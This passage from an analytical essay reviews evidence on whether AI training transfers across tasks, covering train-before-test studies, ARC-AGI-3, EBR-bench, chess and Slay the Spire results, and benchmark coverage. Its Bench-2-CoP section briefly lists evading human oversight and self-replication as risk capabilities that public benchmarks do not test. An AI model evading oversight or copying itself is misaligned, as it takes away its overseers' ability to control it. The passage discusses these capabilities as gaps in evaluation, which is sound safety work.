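where $A$ is accuracy, $C$ is the computing power used in pre-training, $c_e$ is the level at which models begin to beat guessing, and $r$ is the score from guessing. $N$ is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the newer models' advantage at equal computing power. It came to 7 points on MMLU and 19 points on GSM8K, a test of multi-step mathematics problems. The researchers then trained every model, old and new, on the same large set of exercises for each test. Afterwards the remaining advantage was small and not statistically significant.

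In a further experiment, the newer models had no visible lead on two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, until the researchers rewrote the questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format. Much of what the newer models had gained was apparently skill at that format, which carried over to new subjects only when the questions used it.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, turned this adjustment into a general evaluation method. They tested 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters on 24 benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. For each benchmark, they trained a copy of every model on the benchmark's training questions and then scored it on the test questions, producing 1,464 trained models in total.

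Preparation greatly increased the agreement between the benchmarks' rankings of models. Zhang and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The average rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, this means that two benchmarks ranked, on average, 76 per cent of model pairs in the same order before preparation and 88 per cent after it. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks, and the first principal component's share of the variance rose from 70 to 86 per cent.

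Preparing models for each benchmark removed disagreement among the benchmark results, which supports the contingent account. If practice for one benchmark had prepared a model for all the others, separate practice for each would have changed little. Much of the difference between models in ordinary testing therefore seems to come from preparation for particular tests, and users get the model without further training for their own task.

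The 86 per cent shows that models which learn well from one set of exercises also learn well from others. It is not evidence of transfer, though it may look like support for the deep account. Each copy took only the test for which it had just practised, so nobody measured whether practice for a medical exam helped with mathematics. The shared factor rises with the computing power used in pre-training, and the largest models had 200 times as many parameters as the smallest. More pre-training could raise all the scores by building one general ability, or a bigger model could absorb more of everything in its data.

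On either reading, a model can have the basis for an ability and still perform badly for lack of practice. A neglected ability would show the same pattern, and it would be easy to repair, at least if it resembled those in the study. The choice of benchmarks slightly favours this conclusion, because Zhang and colleagues left out six with odd fine-tuning results, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve.

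### Learning mathematics or revealing it

Train-before-test needs training questions, which many benchmarks lack. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) describes an alternative. The model first practises on a single question with a known answer, which teaches it what the task looks like. It then answers each benchmark question many times, and reinforcement learning rewards its most common answer, without using the correct one. To check that models were not simply adapting to particular questions, Wang and Heckel also had them practise on half of a test and scored them on the other half. The results were nearly the same.

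A majority vote brings in no outside knowledge, so it can make a model more consistent but can't easily teach it mathematics it doesn't know. In ordinary testing, versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with special training in mathematics scored 27 points higher on average than the base model. Yet the gap nearly disappeared after all of the models had gone through the majority-vote procedure. An exception was a model trained on the output of the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. It kept a consistent lead, probably because it had learned something new.

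If most gains in mathematics come from skills already present after pre-training, that may explain the high ratios in the mathematics column. Logic practice may have improved mathematics as much as mathematics practice did because neither taught much mathematics, and either was enough to get the model to use what it already knew. Yang and colleagues similarly suggest that because the pre-training data contained a lot of mathematics and few puzzles, almost any training activates mathematical skills, while puzzle-solving skills have to be learned. They did not test this explanation.

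Some of the 20-odd points that every kind of training added in Yang and colleagues' study may have been available without training. Yang and colleagues and Yin and colleagues started with the same model and tested it on the same 500 problems. Yang and colleagues recorded about 40 per cent before training and between 58 and 66 per cent after it, while Yin and colleagues recorded 71.6 per cent before any training. Prompts and sampling settings presumably account for the difference. They matter a great deal, since the copy Yang and colleagues trained on mathematics scored 82.8 per cent in a separate final evaluation instead of 66.3.

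Quick gains also look more like a model using skills it already had than learning new ones. In the conversation experiment, training on 1,000 prompts raised the MATH-500 score from 71.6 to 76.4 per cent, and training on 5,000 raised it only to 79.2. On HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, the copy trained on 1,000 prompts did slightly better than the one trained on 5,000. The quality of open-ended answers, however, kept rising throughout.

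However, training improved more than the formatting of answers. Yin and colleagues sorted the errors on MATH-500 and found that correct reasoning with a badly formatted answer was rare even before training, at 1.8 per cent. Reasoning errors fell from 26.6 per cent to about 20. The model may have learned to apply familiar methods more reliably, which would help users even if training added no new knowledge.

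This matters for the argument about neglect because it links transfer to the pre-training data. An ability that is common in ordinary text may improve with almost any later training, even if no one tests for it, but the knights-and-knaves and puzzle results suggest that a rare one would depend on someone building an environment for it.

### Programming skills in a larger model

Most of these experiments used models with a few billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, worked with Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters. They trained it once through 1,700 programming tasks written by experts at the data company Surge AI, where all three researchers work. In 1,000 of the tasks, the model had to change an existing program, and hidden tests checked both the requested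 change and the behaviour that was supposed to stay the same. In the other 700 it had to produce something on the command line. The score rose on all six outside benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Difference from the training tasks | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Same format | 60.1 | 64.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Same format, new harness | 67.4 | 82.0 |
| DeepSWE | Larger features to build | 31.0 | 43.4 |
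| Terminal-Bench 3 | Harder tasks, open internet | 1.4 | 12.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | Revision of Terminal-Bench 3 | 0.0 | 7.6 |
| SWE-Marathon | Projects lasting hours, new harness | 5.0 | 25.0 |

The 20-point gain on SWE-Marathon is four more tasks out of 20, and neither it nor the gain on SWE-Bench Pro is statistically significant alone. Pooled across the benchmarks, the improvement is very unlikely to be chance, even on those released after the company had collected its training tasks. The smallest gain came on a benchmark with the same format as the training tasks, so the table gives no evidence that the benefit shrinks as benchmarks differ more from those tasks. But the benchmarks also differ in difficulty, and nobody trained a second copy of the model directly on tasks like DeepSWE's for comparison, so the transfer ratios are unknown.

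The researchers also read the records of tasks that only the trained model solved. One task listed 20 requirements, including that two functions belong to a particular object. The original model wrote working functions but put them elsewhere, and failed 16 of 137 tests. The trained model passed all 137. On another task, the model had to write a program that decompresses files, but it had no compressed files to test the program on. The trained model first wrote a compressor to make some.

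Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model already had most of the knowledge it needed and that it had learned to finish its work properly. This fits the results from before training, when the median failed attempt on DeepSWE already passed 86 per cent of the tests for the requested feature. Because such a benchmark gives no credit for a nearly complete solution, a modest improvement in thoroughness can raise the score a lot.

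A habit of checking one's work could plausibly help far outside programming. The same group reports that training a model on long office tasks, none of them software engineering, raised its score on SWE-Bench Pro from 20.5 to 26.3 per cent. This is some of the best evidence here against a strict contingent account, because the two kinds of work need different knowledge. However, both require a model to carry out many steps with software tools and meet a list of requirements at the end.

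### Games, mathematics and code as training material

Some kinds of training may teach habits that help more on other tasks. *GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) trained separate copies of Qwen3.5-4B on 100 games, 100 mathematics problems or 100 programming problems. The games ranged from puzzles to dungeon exploration, and the model saw each one as a grid of text characters. Each copy then attempted 3,100 problems from Reasoning Gym, which includes algebra, geometry, graphs and games. The original model got 56.0 per cent right, compared with 63.5 per cent after training on games, 62.3 per cent after mathematics and 59.0 per cent after programming.

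Training on games had a small but statistically significant lead over training on mathematics, and the comparison favours games in two ways. Reasoning Gym contains games, and the game-trained copy played new rounds of each game, while the other copies worked through fixed sets of problems. The changes on MathArena, which uses recent mathematics competitions, and on SWE-bench were inconclusive. Gains on short reasoning problems from training on games evidently do not guarantee gains in competition mathematics or work on real software.

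The larger gap was between mathematics and programming, and other experiments also suggest a gap between the two. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026) trained small models to pick the best of several candidate solutions. Training on mathematical solutions improved the models' ability to pick programs about 0.8 times as much as training on programs did, although both gains were only about two points. Training on programs improved their ability to pick mathematical solutions about a third as much as training on mathematical solutions did, averaged over three competitions. *ROSS* (2026) reports that further training a 35-billion-parameter model on mathematics improved every measured score in programming and instruction-following, while training it on code lowered one mathematics score by 1.8 points and raised two others by 1.6 and 2.7.

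The cause may be the grading more than the subject. Toshniwal and colleagues point out that a faulty program can pass a short set of tests, whereas automatic checks of mathematical answers are seldom wrong, so training on code gives the model a noisier signal. If the pattern also holds in the leading models, a company that concentrated on programming would fall behind in mathematics, as Claude models did for several generations.

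Training on one task may not improve performance on others, even when their subject matter is similar. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) reports a test of *SocialRL*, a training method for social reasoning, on six tasks that all involved dealing with other people, such as haggling over a sale or negotiating a job offer. A 4-billion-parameter model was trained on each task separately and tested on the other five. Transfer was clearest between tasks where the interaction had a similar structure. Training on the Marketplace task made the model very good at that task but did not improve its average performance on the others.

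### The distances that the evidence covers

Transfer is best documented between tasks that share a format or working method. Training on programming tasks improves performance on other programming tasks, including longer ones and ones in a different harness, and training on one multiple-choice exam helps with the next. An evaluator can probably test a few such tasks and infer performance on the rest, though the negotiation results suggest that subject is an unreliable guide to similarity.

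Between moderately distant fields, such as mathematics, logic, science and conversation, the ratios range from 0.05 to more than 1, and they depend as much on which field the model was trained on as on which two fields are paired. All of these ratios come from small models. Doubling the model's size left the ratios on MATH-500 and AlpacaEval almost unchanged, but the leading models may be hundreds of times larger. The one experiment with a trillion-parameter model covered only programming.

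There is almost no evidence on more distant transfer. The longest step with a clear gain in a realistic job is from office work to software, and both are computer tasks with explicit requirements. None of these experiments trained a model on mathematics or code and then tested how well it translated into a language with little written text, or how well it remembered a client's wishes over months of work. Untested abilities that far from the training tasks would depend most on transfer, and the puzzle results are a reason not to assume it happens.

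## Testing models on unfamiliar puzzles and games

Outsiders can't retrain a leading model to see how far its training carries over, but they can test it on something its developer probably never trained it for. In Epoch AI's analysis of benchmark scores, Burnham proposes finding an uncontaminated benchmark of some unusual ability and checking whether its scores follow the general factor.

The test needs an ability unusual enough that no developer has worked on it. Under the strict contingent account, a model that is strong overall should then do no better than a weak one, while under the deep account it should do better without any preparation. If the strong model does better, that would show that training carries over to new tasks, but not that a single ability is responsible.

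Burnham notes that outsiders don't know what a model saw in training, so they can't tell what counts as unusual for it. If the model has practiced similar tasks without their knowledge, it will look more general than it is. Burnham also suspects that benchmarks attract attention when the top models fail them. If so, the best-known unusual tests are not a fair sample, and they make models look less general than they are.

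### ARC-AGI

The AI researcher François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI, in 2019 as a set of puzzles that nobody could prepare for. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the format. Each task shows a few pairs of grids, typically three, with each cell in one of ten colours. The solver works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. In an easy task, the rule might be to keep the largest shape and delete the others. Every task has its own rule, and the rules rely only on ideas that children have by about age four, such as objects and small numbers. Two people who tried the private tasks of the first version scored 97 and 98 per cent.

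By late 2025, at least one leading model had evidently seen ARC in training, which makes ARC less suitable as the test Burnham wants. Chollet and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think the grids as plain numbers, without mentioning ARC or colours. The model still wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning, the colours ARC uses for those numbers. Its training data almost certainly contained a good deal of ARC material, though Chollet and colleagues can't tell whether this was deliberate.

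A model can learn the colours used in ARC-AGI without having learned the answers, and the official scores come from private tasks. But Chollet and colleagues argue that reasoning models have made a new kind of overfitting possible, in which a model trained on many public tasks can adapt to private ones if the two sets are similar enough. They believe this is happening with the first two versions of ARC-AGI, although they can't say how much it has raised the scores.

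A good score on those versions doesn't necessarily reflect general ability. The Tiny Recursive Model, which won a prize in the 2025 competition, scored 45 per cent on the first version and 8 per cent on the second. It has 7 million parameters, far too few for a general-purpose chatbot. The contingent account predicts that scores on these versions would rise once developers had ARC material to train on. The deep account also predicts rising scores, so they no longer help to decide between the two.

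The third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and replaced the grids with 135 small games, according to the blogger ddxgz in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*. Players get no instructions and have to discover the rules and the goal by acting. Ordinary people could solve every game. The magazine R&D World reports that every leading model scored below 1 per cent at the launch, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest at 0.50 per cent. GPT-5.5 later scored 0.43 per cent. These results were hard to reconcile with the deep account, because AI systems had already reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and almost none of that ability seemed to help them with simple games.

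This had changed by September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for OpenAI's new model in two harnesses. The standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, carries forward only the notes the model saves. The other uses OpenAI's tools, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense the conversation when it gets long.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | OpenAI's harness (%) |
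|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

The choice of harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. Astra scored far higher at the lowest reasoning setting in OpenAI's harness than it did at its best in the standard one. If a capability is what a model can do when properly equipped, 99.9 per cent is the better estimate of Astra's ability to work out these games. The standard harness also measures how well a model manages with only its own notes, which is a different ability but still worth knowing about.

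The harness probably doesn't explain the whole rise since March. Even in the standard harness, Astra never scored below 17.5 per cent, while the earlier models all scored below 1 per cent.

A jump this sudden could come from a general ability as well as from special training. In the formula behind Epoch AI's index, the score depends on $\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)$, the benchmark's slope times the gap between capability and difficulty. Going from 0.43 to 62.7 per cent requires this product to rise by about 6. On the hypothetical benchmark with a slope of 2, the step from GPT-4o to GPT-5 raised it by less than 2. For a general ability to explain the jump, ARC-AGI-3 would therefore need a very steep slope. It may have one, because ARC Prize observes that leading models tend either to miss how a game works or, once they have understood it, to play about as efficiently as people.

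Astra's play also looks like reasoning about something new. It invented a compact notation for the objects and rules of each game, and with OpenAI's harness at maximum effort it needed fewer actions than the median successful human on 96 per cent of levels. Memorised solutions wouldn't explain that, but practice on similar games might, since it could teach a model to explore, write down the rules and plan. ARC Prize doesn't discuss whether OpenAI gave Astra such practice. Some of the games are public, and a developer had about six months to build similar ones.

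The launch scores therefore fit the contingent account better. Astra's scores would be strong evidence for broad transfer if OpenAI had not trained it on similar games, and much weaker evidence if it had. Comparing models from different companies would help. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both score 169 on Epoch AI's general index. If general ability determines performance on ARC-AGI-3, the two should do about equally well on it when each uses its own developer's harness.

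### Learning a board game through practice

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out a new game, while EBR-bench, which Epoch AI launched in July 2026, tests whether a model gets better at a game with practice. It uses Earthborne Rangers, in which a player explores a wilderness and can complete up to 21 objectives. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) explains the choice. The game is obscure, so models are unlikely to know it well from training. It consists almost entirely of cards, so poor vision shouldn't hold them back. It is also long. An experienced person needs two to four hours for the introductory part that the benchmark uses.

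In the first experiments, each model played this part 10 or 30 times, with the rulebook, a card database and a map. Only the last fifth of the games counted, so the model could experiment and take notes in the earlier ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not improve over 30 games and stayed far below an expert's 20 objectives.

The models' main weakness was managing fatigue, a mechanic that removes cards from the player's deck. An in-game day ends when the deck runs out. An expert takes about 0.6 points of fatigue per round and lasts about 15 rounds a day, while random play takes 3.5 points and lasts 5.3 rounds. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both took 2.1 points and lasted 7.7 rounds. The models also tried few different decks, although the strongest deck may score twice as much as the weakest. A guide with an experienced player's advice added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, but a later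 guide with step-by-step instructions helped more.

Epoch AI took these results as evidence that models "remain fairly limited by their training distributions". It thought focused training would plausibly raise the scores and that companies had probably not made it a priority. On this account, the ability to learn is itself a contingent capability, and the flat scores fit that well. But the same experiments contain some evidence for transfer. Newer models did modestly better than those of a year earlier because they started from a higher level, and Epoch AI expected leading models to beat many human beginners in their first games. They were probably not trained on Earthborne Rangers, so that skill presumably came from other training. However, the estimates were noisy, and GPT-5.2 may have been about as good as GPT-5.5.

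GPT-6 Astra then found a way to use one card to avoid much of the fatigue and travel, and got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts, according to a summary on Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* page. Earlier models had played the card without discovering how much it could do. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes the approach as legitimate, since the best human player had used it too. But Epoch AI banned the card in September 2026 because it wanted to measure learning across the whole game, not whether a model could find "one weird trick". Several other leading models scored about the same with and without the card.

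The ban makes sense for the benchmark's purpose, but it complicates the comparison between the two accounts. Under the deep account, a stronger model should be more likely to discover a powerful strategy in an obscure game. But because one discovery was enough for a perfect score, the jump in score also exaggerated how much better Astra was at the rest of the game.

For comparison, Epoch AI paid 15 people to play under similar conditions, and 13 finished. They could play up to ten games, of which the last two counted, and earned bonuses for high scores. The best player completed all 21 objectives. The participants came from the benchmark creators' personal and professional networks, so they are not a random sample of the public. Since Astra's release, leading models have scored above the median participant on average and have occasionally matched the best.

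A high score does not show that a model has learned anything, because it may have been good from the start. Epoch AI therefore also calculates a learning score:

$$L = S_{\text{practice}} - S_{\text{no practice}}$$

The learning score is the model's better result in two scored games after eight practice games, minus its better result in a separate run of only two games, where it is told to score as high as possible from the start. In July, the learning scores were close to zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from practice in one setting, and other leading models gained two or three.

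More recently, Ou described Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten games, in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*. This is a little hard to reconcile with the five objectives for Opus 5.5, which may have been peculiar to one set-up. The comparison with people also needs some care. Because people's memories can't be erased, Epoch AI measures their learning by subtracting each participant's score in the first two games from the final score. Participants knew that those early games wouldn't count, so they may have tried less hard to score in them, which would make their learning look larger than it was.

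The harness also affects scores here. When a conversation gets too long, the harness replaces it with a summary, which is called compaction. In August, Epoch AI found that compacting earlier raised GPT-5.5's score by 13.3 percentage points, or nearly three objectives, and lowered Claude Fable 5's by 11.9. This one setting changed scores by as much as most models later gained from practice. The learning score should be less sensitive to such settings because it compares a model with itself. But Generality Labs, which audits benchmarks, concluded that the July version was weaker because it did not bring out what models could do, and Epoch AI largely accepted this. The harness may therefore explain some of the models' failure to learn in July.

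Even so, the later gains are evidence against a strict contingent account. Epoch AI has seen more capable models take better notes and learn more from them. Developers may well have trained models to keep notes during long programming or office tasks, but if so, the habit carried over to an obscure board game. Direct training on the game can't be ruled out, though it would be inconvenient because Epoch AI doesn't distribute the copyrighted material and a developer would have to build its own version.

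### Chess positions that nobody has seen

Chess puzzles test models on new positions in a familiar game. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) describes 100 puzzles made by a program that simulated games. The first six moves by each side were random, and the chess engine Stockfish, set to a random strength, played the rest. Stockfish at full strength then searched these games for positions with a single best move that the weaker version had missed. The program threw out puzzles with an obvious capture and kept about one position for every five games. A model receives the position as a line of text and has to name the best move.

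Five human players each tried 20 of the puzzles. Two of them, rated 2400 and 2035 by the US Chess Federation, solved 75 per cent. The other three, including one rated 2265, solved between 40 and 50 per cent. These figures are rough because each puzzle counts for five percentage points. When Epoch AI published the benchmark in December 2025, the best model solved less than 40 per cent of the full set, which is slightly easier than the sample the people saw. Several generations of models have appeared since then.

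Each position is new, but these puzzles only partly meet Burnham's request. Models are trained on a lot of chess from books and websites, so differences between them could reflect how much chess their developers included. The LessWrong forum post *a fast and loose clustering of llm benchmarks* groups benchmarks by which models do well on them and includes the joke that "chess puzzles are AGI", presumably because results on them correlate with general capability. The deep account predicts this correlation, but the contingent account also allows it if companies with more resources have more chess in their data.

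Tests are more informative when they vary how familiar the positions are. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) used 500 positions of each of three kinds. Familiar positions had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. Nearby positions came from ten random moves by each side and were not in the database. Strange positions had the kings and up to ten other pieces per side placed on random squares.

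The study measures the quality of a move in centipawns, hundredths of the value of a pawn. The loss is how much worse the position became according to Stockfish, up to a limit of 1,000, and an illegal move counts as 1,000. At their lowest reasoning settings, two of the models did as follows:

| Positions | Gemini 3 Flash: average loss | Illegal moves (%) | Claude Opus 4.6: average loss | Illegal moves (%) |
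|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 14 | 0.2 | 35 | 2.2 |
| Nearby | 207 | 8.2 | 434 | 17.0 |
| Strange | 729 | 51.6 | 830 | 72.0 |

Strange positions may simply be harder, so the rise in average loss is weak evidence by itself. The illegal moves are better evidence, because a bishop moves the same way wherever it stands, and a model that had fully learned the rules should not break them more often on an odd board. Leela Chess Zero, an engine trained only on chess, made no illegal moves. The result fits the contingent account and would be an extreme case of it, because skill in familiar positions didn't carry over reliably to strange ones even within a single game. However, some of Claude's illegal moves were badly formatted answers, and the study tested no people.

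When GPT-5 did a moderate amount of reasoning first, its average loss fell by 65 per cent in strange positions, to 299 centipawns, and by 77 per cent in familiar ones, to 12. Pleiss and colleagues also divide these percentages by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) the model wrote while reasoning. The gain per token was much smaller in strange positions, so they suggest that reasoning mainly helps a model use what it has memorised.

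This conclusion depends heavily on the use of percentages. The published figures imply that the loss fell by about 547 centipawns in strange positions and about 40 in familiar ones. That is roughly 32 and 12 centipawns per 1,000 tokens, respectively, so by this measure reasoning helped more where the model could rely less on memory. This comparison is also imperfect, because GPT-5 had little left to gain in familiar positions, but it makes the study weaker evidence against general reasoning than the paper suggests. Leading models normally reason before they answer, so the scores at the lowest reasoning settings also understate the performance users get.

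### An old game and its sequel

Slay the Spire, a video game in which the player builds a deck of cards while climbing a tower, allows another comparison between a familiar game and a new one. Models know a lot about the original, which is nearly ten years old, while the sequel came out in 2026. Epoch AI's benchmark SpireClimb has models play both by clicking on the screen. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) reports that leading models could barely beat the original only months before October, when the best won more than 90 per cent of their runs at the easiest setting and GPT-6 Astra won 98 per cent.

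At the hardest setting, Mantell and Stewart put Astra's success rate at 17 per cent in the original and 35 per cent in the sequel. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Top human players win an estimated 85 per cent of runs in the original and 95 per cent in the sequel. Astra won a fifth as often as these players in the original and more than a third as often in the sequel. If its skill had come mainly from reading about the original, it would probably have fallen further behind people in the sequel.

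This is decent evidence of transfer, but only between two games that have much in common. Training in computer use may also explain part of the rapid improvement. Developers want their models to operate ordinary software, and a model that has learned to click on the right things will lose fewer games to misclicks. That would still be transfer, but it would not show that models had become better strategists.

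Specialised training can produce much stronger play. *Amber Eye*, by the programmer 8e9f, describes an engine that learned the original game from scratch by playing 13.8 million games in about a month on a desktop computer. The engine won 90 of 100 runs at the highest difficulty with one of the game's characters. GPT-6.1 Sol, the best language model at the hardest setting, won 20 per cent of its runs. The conditions differ, and the engine doesn't have to find buttons on a screen. Still, the gap suggests that general progress has so far given language models only part of the skill that direct training on the game can produce.

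### New tests and old ones

A new test doesn't stay unfamiliar for long. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all reported ARC-AGI results in 2025, and once companies advertise a score, they have a reason to train for it. Later scores on any of these benchmarks may therefore reflect practice that outsiders can't see. Scores from a benchmark's launch seem safer to rely on, because developers haven't yet had time to react.

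But launch scores have the opposite bias, and it is stronger than Burnham's remark about attention suggests. Designers often choose tasks because models are bad at them. ARC-AGI's puzzles are meant to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". Epoch AI looked for games "where AI systems start out weak", and says it finds its chess puzzles useful partly because no model had come close to a full score. If models could handle nine new games out of ten, designers would probably use the tenth. Choosing tasks this way keeps a test from saturating early, but it also means that low launch scores don't show how models do on unfamiliar tasks in general.

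Changes of harness are easier to account for, because an evaluator can run an old model in the new harness. If the old model improves as much as the new one, the gain came from the harness. This check matters because a harness can have a large effect on scores. Chollet and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro's score on the second version of ARC-AGI rose from 31 to 54 per cent when a program from the company Poetiq had it refine its answers repeatedly. The model itself did not change, but the cost per task rose from $0.81 to $31.

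Rerunning the tests cannot remove the bias in the choice of tasks. To remove it, evaluators would have to list abilities before they knew how models performed on them, and then test a random sample. Models might do well on most of the sample, and those results would count as much as the failures.

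## Measuring what a set of benchmarks leaves out

To draw a random sample of abilities, evaluators first need a list of them. A list also lets them measure what existing benchmarks leave out. *Coverage* is the share of a stated list of abilities that a set of benchmarks tests:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{number of listed abilities that the benchmarks test}}{\text{number of abilities on the list}}$$

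A *coverage gap* is an ability on the list that the benchmarks test little or not at all.

The result depends heavily on who wrote the list. Suppose a software company and a legal advice charity each write down ten abilities they need from a model, and check both lists against the same set of benchmarks:

| Software company's list | Tested? | Advice charity's list | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading long documents | Yes | Reading long documents | Yes |
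| Following written instructions | Yes | Following written instructions | Yes |
| Writing short programs | Yes | Asking for missing facts | No |
| Repairing bugs | Yes | Admitting ignorance | No |
| Using the command line | Yes | Refusing a request politely | No |
| Algebra | Yes | Noticing that a client is upset | No |
| Statistics | Yes | Remembering a case for months | No |
| Answering science questions | Yes | Explaining an official letter simply | No |
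| Designing a screen layout | No | Translating into Somali | No |
| Estimating how long a project will take | No | Knowing local benefit rules | No |

The benchmarks cover 80 per cent of the company's list and 20 per cent of the charity's. A coverage figure means little without its list, because it also depends on how finely the list divides things. If the company replaced "algebra" with five topics in algebra, all of them tested, the benchmarks would cover 12 of the 14 items on its list, or 86 per cent, without any new tests.

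A "yes" in such a table can also overstate how well an ability is tested. Some benchmarks have too few questions about it. A model that succeeds only 55 per cent of the time will get five questions out of five right about once in 20 attempts, so a perfect score on five questions is weak evidence of a reliable ability. Other benchmarks have plenty of questions but report only an average, which hides the results for each ability. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of the mathematics benchmark MATH in which the overall score was 54 per cent and the scores on individual topics ran from 27 to 74 per cent. Averages are the easiest problem to fix, because the evaluator already has the results and only has to publish them by topic, whereas an ability that nobody has tested needs a new benchmark.

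### Sorting questions by a regulator's list

The EU's code of practice for advanced models contains a list of capabilities and propensities. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used this list to sort the questions in six public benchmarks. Their version has 13 capabilities and nine propensities, one fewer of each than the European Commission's published chapter.

They first checked which benchmarks five large developers used in their public documentation, then chose five of them: MMLU, BIG-Bench Hard, CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning), TruthfulQA (questions that tempt a model to repeat common falsehoods) and BBQ (social bias). They added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of 2,500 questions written by experts, to see whether it did any better. The six benchmarks contain 194,955 questions, of which 59 per cent come from MMLU.

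A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read every question and named all the capabilities and propensities that it tested. To check these labels, a team of researchers labelled 597 of the questions by hand, including at least 30 from each benchmark, and settled their disagreements by discussion. Prandi and colleagues measured the agreement between the model and the researchers with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

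where $p_o$ is how often the two agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Gemini reached 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, better than the two other models they tried.

The questions turned out to be very unevenly spread over the list. These are some of the counts:

| Item on the EU's list | Questions |
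|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Lack of performance reliability | 36,258 |
| Processing several kinds of data, such as text and images | 9,502 |
| Long-horizon planning | 851 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 17 |
| Self-reasoning | 11 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
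| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| Automated AI research and development | 0 |

On average, 61.6 per cent of a benchmark's questions tested the tendency to hallucinate and 31.2 per cent tested reliability. These averages give each benchmark equal weight so MMLU doesn't dominate them. One question can have several labels, so the shares for all categories add up to well over 100 per cent.

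The large numbers in the table overstate how much the benchmarks cover. Most of the questions labeled as testing hallucination come from MMLU, because Gemini counted ordinary factual questions on the grounds that a wrong answer is a false statement. Such questions can't show whether a model would admit that it doesn't know the answer. Most of the 9,502 questions labeled as involving several kinds of data contain only text, such as a description of a diagram. Some labels look wrong. Gemini labeled 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as testing a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, and exactly the same number as testing hallucination. Prandi and colleagues take this as a sign that the exam gives harmful use a high priority. It seems more likely that Gemini attached the same set of labels to most of the questions in an academic exam.

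The zeros are more believable, because multiple-choice exams are unlikely to test whether a model can copy itself or hide from its supervisors. The check on the labels does little to confirm them, though. If 100 of the 194,955 questions had tested self-replication, a sample of 597 would probably have contained none of them, so the check would not have shown how well Gemini recognised such questions.

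The choice of benchmarks matters more than the labels. Prandi and colleagues left out tests of coding and mathematics because they saw little connection with safety. But programming is central to offensive hacking, automated AI research and much autonomous work, so coding benchmarks are more likely to test those capabilities than the six benchmarks they kept. Their survey of developers also lists tests from the biosecurity group SecureBio, which both OpenAI and Anthropic used. Including these tests would presumably have raised the count of 17 for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities.

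Developers also run risk evaluations, some confidential and some with outside groups such as METR and Apollo Research. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that such evaluations aren't part of the standard public evidence. That is a fair complaint about accountability, but it doesn't show that developers were unaware of what their models could do.

Some of the gaps have since narrowed. The August 2026 *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* lists four benchmarks for finding and exploiting security flaws, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 93 per cent on one of them, CVE-Bench. Developers also reported scores on two versions of OSWorld, which tests computer use, and on PaperBench, which asks a model to reproduce published AI research and is therefore relevant to one of the three capabilities that had no coverage. ARC-AGI-3 and EBR-bench both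 test whether a model can learn a new task, another capability on the EU's list. Not all of these tests are newer than Bench-2-CoP, but they provide the kind of evidence that its six benchmarks lacked. However, few developers report some of them, and only two of the four leading models in the Indian study had cybersecurity scores. The study didn't look at safety tests, so it doesn't show how well current benchmarks cover self-replication and the evasion of oversight.

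### Rating what each task demands

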